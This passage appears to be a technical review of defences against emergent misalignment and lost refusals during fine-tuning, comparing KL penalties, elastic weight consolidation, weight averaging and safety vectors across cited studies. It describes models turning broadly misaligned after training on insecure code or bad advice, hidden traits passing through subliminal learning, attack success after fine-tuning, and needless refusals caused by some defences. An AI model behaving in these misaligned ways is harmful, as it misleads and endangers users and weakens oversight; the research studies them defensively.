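Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but that is a separate problem from emergent misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A company that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

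### The loss and the prompts it covers

The usual defence adds a KL term to the loss of supervised fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens in the customer's answers. The aligned checkpoint is $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty often needs little extra memory because many companies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching off the added weights recovers the reference model, so there is no need to keep a second copy in memory.

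There is no reward in this loss, so the optimum from training with human feedback does not apply. If the KL divergence puts the reference first, the new optimum is simple. At one position in an answer, let $d$ be the next-token distribution in the customer's data, $q$ the reference's and $p$ the trained model's. Apart from a constant, the loss is $-\sum(d+\lambda q)\ln p$, which is smallest at

$$p^*=\frac{d+\lambda q}{1+\lambda}.$$

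The penalty therefore works like mixing the reference's own answers into the data. At $\lambda=0.1$ the customer's data get about 91% of the weight, and at $\lambda=1$ they get half.

The choice of prompts therefore matters. If developers measure the KL divergence on the customer's data, the two terms conflict at every token where the customer wants a new answer, harmful or not. If they measure it on separate prompts about other subjects, the conflict is only indirect. The model can change its medical advice, for example, while the penalty holds its answers about money and politics in place. But developers must then guess where harmful behaviour might appear, and the penalty may not preserve the model's behaviour on prompts very different from the ones they choose.

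### Five defences compared

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) measured the divergence on the customer's data and compared this penalty with four other defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples.

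The goal was a defence that prevents broad misalignment but still lets the model learn the narrow task, even though that task is harmful. This requirement tests whether the defence is selective. A defence that blocks bad medical advice simply because it is new might also block a harmless new task.

One alternative, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the activations of the fine-tuned and aligned models. Another, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting takes a similar approach using an instruction, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", that the model is given only during training.

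The last defence mixes an extra 5% of harmless examples into the data. Kaczér and colleagues either drew these at random or favoured answers to which the aligned checkpoint gave a much higher probability than several deliberately misaligned models did. They discarded refusals, which ranked highly but led to more incoherent answers. The selection method uses the aligned checkpoint as a reference only to choose data.

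Averaged over the four datasets, with one run on each, the 7-billion-weight model gave these results:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the trained task | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
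| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but it nearly halved how well the model learned the narrow task. Changing $\lambda$ did not solve this for medical advice. At 0.03, the model learned the task fully but still gave misaligned answers to 10.3% of general questions. At 0.3, the misaligned answers disappeared, but the model learned little of the task, with bad medical advice falling from 51.7% to 6.6%. The tradeoff was smaller for insecure code, where $\lambda=0.03$ cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and the model learned the task almost as well as before.

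Selected data did best overall, although the larger model needed more of it. With 5% extra data, the larger model's average general misalignment was 4.5%, compared with 2.8% with the KL penalty. With 50% extra data, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset, and the model still learned most of each narrow task.

The KL penalty lowered accuracy on two of three harmless tasks and slightly raised it on the third. One task changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that 4 + 2 might equal 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but with the penalty the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%. In RL on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without the penalty and 87.7% with a weak one, while a penalty ten times stronger left the model below its starting score of 66.3%. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty raised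 accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%.

The complete failure on altered arithmetic is surprising at $\lambda=0.1$. By the formula above, the customer's answer should still get about 91% of the probability at each token. Even if the divergence runs in the opposite direction and the reference gives that answer only a one-in-a-million chance, its optimal probability is about 69%. Training may have stopped before reaching the optimum, or the code may average the two terms differently over tokens, making the effective $\lambda$ larger than 0.1.

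Varying the coefficient of the activation-distance penalty a hundredfold changed almost nothing, so the penalty was probably too weak to show whether limiting activation distance helps. A more targeted version works much better. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared an aligned Llama model with a misaligned copy and found 20 internal features that could both cause and repair the misbehaviour. During fine-tuning, they penalised those features only when they moved in the harmful direction relative to the aligned checkpoint. Across six kinds of data, this cut broad misalignment by 93% and reduced learning of the narrow task by about 4%, a better trade-off than the KL penalty, preventive steering or inoculation prompting gave.

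### Penalties on separate prompts

A KL penalty seems to work better when it is measured on data other than the fine-tuning data, though it still has drawbacks. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for learning a task without harmful side effects in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The methods included training on these examples directly, a KL penalty measured on them, a penalty on changes in activations, and several ways of keeping weight updates from interfering with the old behaviour.

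The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between the medical task and general alignment. More complicated methods did worse. Adding the examples to the training data slightly lowered general alignment, and giving them enough weight to help also made the model learn the task less well. Even the KL penalty did not remove the trade-off, although longer training reduced it.

In a second test, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the model learned to agree and began to confirm wrong answers too. To counter this, they used examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would affect the alignment examples, did best, but results varied widely between runs. Only examples that corrected wrong divisors, not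 those about capitals, stopped the model from agreeing with wrong divisors, so it seems the protective prompts must resemble the behaviour they are meant to protect.

This may partly explain why adding harmless data worked for Kaczér and colleagues but failed for Azarbal and colleagues. Both teams used roughly 300 examples, but Kaczér's team drew theirs from a broad collection of ordinary user requests, much like the general questions in the test. Azarbal's team also got better results with a more varied safety dataset. Their scoring was stricter than Kaczér's, since they counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 80 out of 100, whereas Kaczér's team set the limit at 30.

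Why a KL penalty works better than added data is still a little puzzling, since in theory the penalty amounts to training on the reference model's own answers. When Kaczér's team added the aligned model's own answers to the training data, the larger model became more coherent, but its misalignment hardly changed on three of the four datasets. The penalty does provide more information per token, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while an added example shows only one next token.

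### Penalties that fade

A penalty need not last throughout training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that fades during training against subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up traits that have no visible connection to those outputs. For example, a teacher model instructed to love owls produces lists of numbers, and a student model trained on the lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

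Their method, liminal training, uses a KL penalty on the training data with the reference first. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed and $\tau$ the fraction taken up by the first pass through the data, then

$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0, & t\le\tau,\\[2pt] \lambda_0\,\dfrac{1-t}{1-\tau}, & t>\tau.\end{cases}$$

With three passes and $\lambda_0=1$, the coefficient is 1 for the first pass, 0.5 at the end of the second and zero at the end of the third. Across five models, training on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When the models were trained on worked mathematics solutions instead, the probability rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it. Mathematics accuracy improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, although the penalty reduced one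 Llama model's gain by about seven points.

Timing can matter a lot, as a test with a more visible trait shows. The teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the researchers then gave the student questions in English. Before training, the student's mathematics accuracy was 29.3%, and a language classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers as French.

| KL penalty | French answers, averaged over training | Mathematics accuracy |
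|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The averages disadvantage the last-pass penalty because two-thirds of that run had no penalty. The low mathematics score is harder to dismiss. The most interesting result came from applying the penalty only during the first pass. The student kept answering in English through two more passes without the penalty, and it learned almost as much mathematics as the unprotected model.

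Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why this works, and they could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment to test it on. The effect also did not appear in at least one simpler system. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) applied the same kind of schedule to small networks that learn to classify digits from a teacher's unrelated outputs. Average accuracy was 49.0% with the penalty and 55.3% without it, a small difference given the variation between runs. The penalty slowed learning at first, but learning sped up as the penalty faded.

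Stopping training early is an alternative that takes less compute, and its results are nearly the opposite. It did not prevent subliminal learning, because the traits can appear quickly. The French habit passed 90% within the first 100 steps. For emergent misalignment, however, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the harm usually appeared late, after 93% of the task learning on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic, because in their runs the model kept improving at the task after misalignment began to grow.

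### A narrow solution and an easier one

In the French test, the habit did not return after the penalty ended, but emergent misalignment did return. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

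Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medical advice. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Eliminating the broad misalignment took twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty on other subjects succeeded. For each medical example, the researchers had GPT-4o write a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They then trained the model on the bad medical advice while penalising any divergence from the original chat model on the parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow task, although training on the medical data alone had not produced this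 result.

A weaker penalty could give a false sense of safety. Some models trained with one also gave no misaligned answers at first, but they became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. Those models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to affect their original answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the change did not cause broad misalignment.

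The researchers then took models with the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned, both with LoRA and with a much simpler method that trains a single vector added to the activations. Conversely, adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution.

Soligo and colleagues used three measures to explain why training favours the general solution:

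- *Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. They scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.
- *Stability* is how well the solution survives noise. They replaced the learned weights $x$ with $x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, for example, $x'$ is $0.8x+0.6y$. At every noise level they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
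- *Significance* is how much a change of a given size alters predictions on text like that used in pretraining. The general solution altered them more.

One possible reason for the difference in loss is that a narrow model must detect when to misbehave. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the harmful answer in the data a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is about 0.11. A narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 on most medical questions, but it misclassifies one in twenty as non-medical and gives the answer 0.01. Its average loss is about 0.28, because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, even rare ones. Nobody has shown that this happens inside these models. In slides about the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

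Other experiments fit the idea of an easier solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the data equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. In *BLOCK-EM*, broad misalignment gradually returned during longer training even though the penalty on the 20 features was still active. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found other features in the same layer that could produce the misalignment, and blocking those too kept its rate lower. Further training had reached the general solution through features the original penalty didn't cover.

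### An attractor that is not a checkpoint

When the KL penalty ended, the medical model moved farther from its reference, the aligned chat model. It moved to the general solution, whose KL divergence from the chat model was about twice that of the narrow solution on both medical and general questions. The penalty had pulled the model toward the aligned checkpoint. Without it, training moved the model to the solution that fitted the medical data most easily, which was not a checkpoint saved from an earlier stage.

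Kaczér and colleagues mention forgetting of alignment training as a partial explanation for emergent misalignment. Forgetting alone would uncover behaviour that alignment had suppressed, but the bad examples also add something that the pretrained model does not show by default. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model that had never had alignment training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code.

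Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. On the two larger question sets, most misaligned models had significantly different harmlessness scores from their pretrained versions. The average correlation between the misaligned and pretrained scores was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Pretraining seems to influence which questions a misaligned model answers harmfully, but fine-tuning has not simply returned the model to its pretrained state.

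Harmful behavior after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that a model has reverted to its pre-intervention checkpoint. Pushing the model away from that checkpoint might not help, since the solution that fine-tuning reaches most easily could lie in another direction.

How firmly training pulls a model towards general misalignment is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason misalignment generalises so broadly is still contested, and that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. Soligo's experiment produced no misaligned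 answers with the penalty and general misalignment without it. Scoring alone probably can't explain a difference that large, but it may explain smaller differences between defences.

The experiment also shows that it matters how distance is measured. The generally misaligned solution was farther from the aligned model in KL divergence than the narrow solution, but it usually needed a smaller change to the weights. A KL penalty on the right prompts therefore favours the narrow solution, while a penalty on the size of the weight change alone could favour the general one.

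## Elastic weight consolidation and weight averaging

A KL penalty compares two models' outputs, so developers have to choose prompts and run both models on them throughout training. A penalty on the weights avoids both steps. The simplest is an L2 penalty, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$ to the new task's loss, where $\theta^*$ is the reference checkpoint's weights. It penalizes a change of a given size equally for every weight, even though some weights probably matter far more to a model's refusals than others.

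Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty that pulls a network's weights toward their earlier values, with a stronger pull on the weights that matter most to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for networks that learn several tasks in a row. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for important weights.

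### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A, such as refusing harmful requests, and now has to learn task B, such as answering tax questions. Treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\ln p(D_B\mid\theta)+\ln p(\theta\mid D_A)-\ln p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights. All the information from task A is in the middle term, so a developer who knew that term exactly could train on task B without using task A's data again.

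Nobody can compute it for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$, the weights after task A. The slope is zero at the peak of the distribution, so close to $\theta^*$ the first thing that matters is the curvature, meaning how quickly the loss on task A steepens as a weight moves away. Fisher information provides an estimate of that curvature. For weight $i$ it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability:

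$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

Minus the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, which gives the EWC loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2.$$

In a strict Bayesian treatment, the amount of data from task A would determine $\lambda$. In practice, developers tune it, and Kirkpatrick's team set it to 400 in their video game experiments.

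For small weight changes, the same quadratic also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on task A's prompts, which is about half the Fisher-weighted squared distance. EWC is therefore roughly a KL penalty on those prompts, but the developer needs them only once, to compute the Fisher values. The choice of prompts still matters, because Fisher values computed on mathematics problems give little information about which weights matter for refusals.

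EWC is still in use. *Act on What You See* (2026) first trained a robot's navigation model to behave considerately around people, then to slow down or stop before collisions. The paper computed Fisher values on scenes without danger and used EWC to keep the second stage from overwriting what the model had learned in the first.

### Two weights

Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of $\frac12\times100\times0.1^2=0.5$. Moving the second by 0.7 adds $\frac12\times1\times0.7^2=0.245$. The second move is seven times longer but does about half the damage. A plain L2 pull with $\lambda=1$ would get this backwards, penalizing the first move by 0.005 and the second by 0.245.

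The two penalties also lead to different solutions. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the new task's loss for each is $\frac12(\theta_i-1)^2$, which is minimized at 1. With EWC, each weight settles at $1/(1+F_i)$, which is about 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A plain pull needs a coefficient of about 100 to hold the first weight at 0.01, and that coefficient holds the second weight at about 0.01 too.

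Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with another shuffle. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. The plain pull reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task, while EWC let the network retain the earlier tasks and learn the new one. In a replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that a network trained with EWC forgot much less than one trained ordinarily, though it learned slightly more slowly.

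The results on Atari games were more mixed. With ordinary training on ten games, the combined score never exceeded the equivalent of human-level play on one game, because learning each new game erased what the network had learned from the last. EWC let one network play several of the games, but not as well as ten separate networks.

### What the Fisher estimate misses

To find out why, Kirkpatrick's team added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative. But noise restricted to directions that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher estimate still did harm. The researchers concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

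One reason may be that EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, with one value per weight, which amounts to assuming that the weights act independently. The full matrix $F$ has an entry for every pair of weights and gives the exact quadratic penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F(\theta-\theta^*)$. EWC doesn't use it because a model with a billion weights would need $10^{18}$ entries.

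Weights often don't affect the output independently, so a penalty that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can be too small or too large. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of 100 weights, and every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1. If every weight rises by 0.1, the sum rises by 10 and the full penalty at $\lambda=1$ is 50, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.5. If half the weights rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the output doesn't change and the full penalty is zero, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.5.

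Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the diagonal's relative error in an image generator small enough for them to compute the full matrix. The error was close to 1.0 throughout, about as bad as replacing the matrix with zeros. In the example with 100 weights it would be 0.995. They replaced the diagonal with a single direction, the average gradient, which takes no more storage. Together with rehearsal of generated images, this more than halved forgetting on their largest dataset. Their argument depends on how image generators learn to remove noise, so a single direction may not be enough for a language model.

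A second problem is that the Gaussian approximates the old task well only near $\theta^*$. Suppose one weight $w$ sets a model's probability of refusing, $\sigma(w)$, and the aligned checkpoint refuses 99% of the time. The Fisher value is then only $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, because a small change in $w$ barely changes a probability so close to 1. If $w$ moves far enough to halve the refusal rate, the EWC penalty at $\lambda=1$ is about 0.1, while the true KL divergence, with the reference as the first argument, is about 0.6. EWC can therefore underprotect a behaviour because the model was very consistent about it, as developers want models to be about refusals.

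### How EWC compares at preserving refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared how well EWC and several other continual-learning methods preserve refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned this aligned checkpoint with LoRA on school mathematics, film reviews or programming.

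Three of the rival methods rehearse the old task using stored safety examples, which made up 5% of the new data:

- *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) stores the aligned checkpoint's raw output scores on those examples and penalises the new model for departing from them.
- *A-GEM* removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on the stored examples.
- *Refresh Learning* trains on the examples directly, with a small unlearning step before each update.

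Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. It keeps the model's final internal activations on the customer's data close to the aligned checkpoint's, so it needs no safety data. MagMax, a merging method, compares the change that safety training made to each weight with the change after fine-tuning, and applies the larger change to the original pretrained model.

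Attack success here is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, as judged by another model and averaged over three test sets.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths accuracy | Attack success after code | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
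| LwF (distillation) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM (rehearsal) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER (rehearsal) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh (rehearsal) | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

After fine-tuning on mathematics, EWC failed to prevent most of the damage to refusals. On programming, it protected refusals fairly well, but the model lost more than half its score. A larger $\lambda$ might have fixed the first problem and a smaller one the second, but Alssum and colleagues report no other values, so their results may understate how well EWC works when tuned. On film reviews, where plain fine-tuning did little harm, EWC reduced attack success from 6.2% to 1.6% and accuracy from 95.4% to 92.2%.

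The comparison also gives rehearsal methods an advantage, because they train on refusals throughout. But LwF trains on none and still beat EWC easily on both tasks in the table. LwF resembles the activation penalty that had no effect on emergent misalignment in Kaczér's experiments, so its success here makes it more likely that the earlier penalty was too weak.

LwF became much less effective than DER when the researchers put more harmful examples into the mathematics data. With 10% harmful examples, attack success was 2.7% with LwF and 2.3% with DER. With 20%, it was 55.6% with LwF and 3.5% with DER. As with a KL penalty, the choice of prompts probably explains the difference, because LwF measures closeness on the customer's data, including the harmful examples, while DER measures it on separate safety prompts. However, DER led to more needless refusals. After training on the data with 10%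 harmful examples, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 3.0% for LwF. The researchers left EWC out of these tests because it had already done poorly on harmless data.

EWC may also control the wrong distance. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only the weights or only the activations is not enough to keep a model safe during fine-tuning, and proposes constraining both.

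### Protecting directions instead of single weights

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlignGuard-LoRA to address the diagonal problem. For each layer that LoRA changes, the method estimates a full Fisher matrix and finds its eigenvectors, the directions in weight space that together account for all of the layer's sensitivity. This is feasible because the method works with small LoRA matrices one layer at a time. It keeps the most sensitive directions, enough to cover about 80% of the total sensitivity.

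If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the method splits the LoRA update $\Delta W$ into two parts:

$$\Delta W_A=P\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W_T=(I-P)\,\Delta W.$$

The first part gets a strong Fisher-weighted penalty, $\lambda_A\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\|^2$, and the second, which is meant to learn the new task, gets a milder one. A "collision" penalty also discourages the two parts from changing the same weights. In the example with 100 weights, the method would identify raising them all together as the one sensitive direction, penalise it, and leave the model free to make changes that cancel out.

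Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of safety than with standard LoRA, and little or no loss of performance on the new tasks. Removing the split between the two parts increased the loss of safety by 22%. But they tested only one Llama 3 model, partly on a benchmark of their own, and the method is sensitive to its settings.

A deeper worry is that Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, whereas EWC computes it on the old task to find which weights that task depends on. They did confirm that moving the weights along their high-Fisher directions reduces refusals, but this may only show that these directions affect almost everything the model does. In that case, the penalty protects refusals by slowing learning in general. Computing Fisher values from harmful prompts paired with refusals would test this and would be closer to the original idea of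 EWC.

### Averaging two checkpoints

Weight averaging applies no pull during training. The developer trains freely and then mixes the result with the reference, one weight at a time:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the new model's share, so at 0.7 a weight that went from 2.0 to 3.0 ends up at 2.7. When the new task's loss curves equally in all directions, as in the example with two weights, averaging has the same effect as the plain L2 pull. In that example, a pull of strength $c$ left both weights a fraction $1/(1+c)$ of the way to the new solution, which is the average with $\lambda=1/(1+c)$. Real losses curve unequally, so the two methods match only roughly. But averaging takes seconds and needs no training data, and a developer can try a dozen values of $\lambda$ after one training run.

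It's surprising that weight averaging works at all. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what a network computes, but averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy can ruin the network. If one unit responded to chemistry and the other to cooking, each unit in the averaged network responds equally to both, and the network can no longer tell chemistry from cooking.

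Two models avoid this problem if they have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have it, presumably because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange the units. Researchers have also tried using connectivity to predict how easily a model relearns what it was trained to forget. Connectivity is always relative to a particular test, so the models on a line may all score well in mathematics while some of them no longer refuse harmful requests.

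### Averaging towards the base model

Early work used weight averaging to recover abilities lost in training. Training from human feedback often lowers scores on older benchmarks, a drop known as the alignment tax. In 2024, Lin and colleagues reduced this drop by averaging the trained model's weights with those of its pretrained version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier point out in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) that that work evaluated the results by accuracy and by how well the models predicted text.

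Hu and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 0.5. On a hard multiple-choice test, the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-12B had an error of 0.02 and the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.53. An equal average of their weights had an error of 0.27 and answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, more than either original version (42.4% and 39.8%).

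The same mix scored only 47.5% on instruction following, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model, so the best mix depends on what the model will be used for.

When the wanted property is safety, the base model is a reference that lacks it. Hu and colleagues also measured safety for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the table, a higher toxicity score means the model is safer, and a higher hazardous-knowledge score means it correctly answers more questions on subjects such as dangerous biology.

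| Share of instruction-tuned model | Gemma: toxicity safety | Gemma: hazardous knowledge | Qwen: toxicity safety | Qwen: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the toxicity safety is lost in the first tenth of the way back to the base model. At a share of 0.9, Gemma had lost about two-thirds of its safety gain over its base model but had recovered only about a fifth of its lost calibration. Qwen had lost its entire safety gain. Such an abrupt drop is odd because accuracy and calibration change smoothly along the same line, and measurements between 0.9 and 1 would help show whether it is real. Gemma's score also stays close to 43.2 for any share up to 0.5, which looks more like the floor of the test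 than a steady level of toxicity.

Averaging hardly changed hazardous knowledge because instruction tuning, which changes what a model will say, had removed little of it. Neither test measures refusals directly, so the sweep can't show how often the mixed models would help with a harmful request.

Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk where the base model is already public, because a mix is at least as safe as the base. Their figures don't quite support this. The Qwen mixes scored slightly below the base on toxicity and slightly above both parents on hazardous knowledge, though these small gaps may be noise. The better objection is that a mix can follow instructions far more reliably than the base. At a share of 0.9, the Gemma mix followed them 76.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the base. A model that has lost much of its safety training but still follows instructions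 could be more useful to a malicious user than the base model.

### Averaging towards an aligned model

Averaging a specialised model with a safer reference can restore safety. In *BYOL* (2026), models specialised in Chichewa and Māori, two languages with little training data, scored worse on bias and toxicity than the ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma-3. Merging them with that instruction-tuned model brought their scores back close to its level without further training, even though the Chichewa specialist had 60% of the weight. All three safety tests were in English, so they don't show how the merged models behave in Chichewa or Māori, where the specialists contributed most.

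A related method adds a *safety vector*, the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}}).$$

The formula uses both kinds of reference at once by moving the fine-tuned model in the direction from the unaligned checkpoint to the aligned one. It is appealing because a company could compute this vector once and add it to every model it fine-tunes from the same base.

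A plain safety vector works better in some domains than in others. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a medical model still gave unsafe responses 23.3% of the time with this vector. In their method, they train the safety vector under a linear approximation of the network, which is meant to separate safety from other skills more cleanly. They then scale the vector down where it would interfere with what the fine-tuned model has learned. This cut unsafe responses on the medical task to 0.2%.

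Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, offer an explanation for such failures. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters (sets of added weights) in eight professional fields. One adapter in each pair learned only the field, and the other also saw safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction the first adapter needed. These corrections pointed in almost unrelated directions across fields, so a vector computed for law would do little to correct an adapter trained on medicine.

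They therefore trained a network to predict the correction from the unsafe adapter's own weights. On average, its corrections reduced attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. That is still well above the 1.4% attack success for adapters trained with safety examples from the start. Each base model needs its own correction network, and Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that the method would stop someone who designed an adapter to defeat it. They also tested only adding safety to pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. Restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened could be easier.

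### When merging loses one kind of safety

Two models can merge badly even when both have had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse adversarial requests. They then merged the two in equal shares, using each of four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, close to the refusal model's 88.0%, but accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

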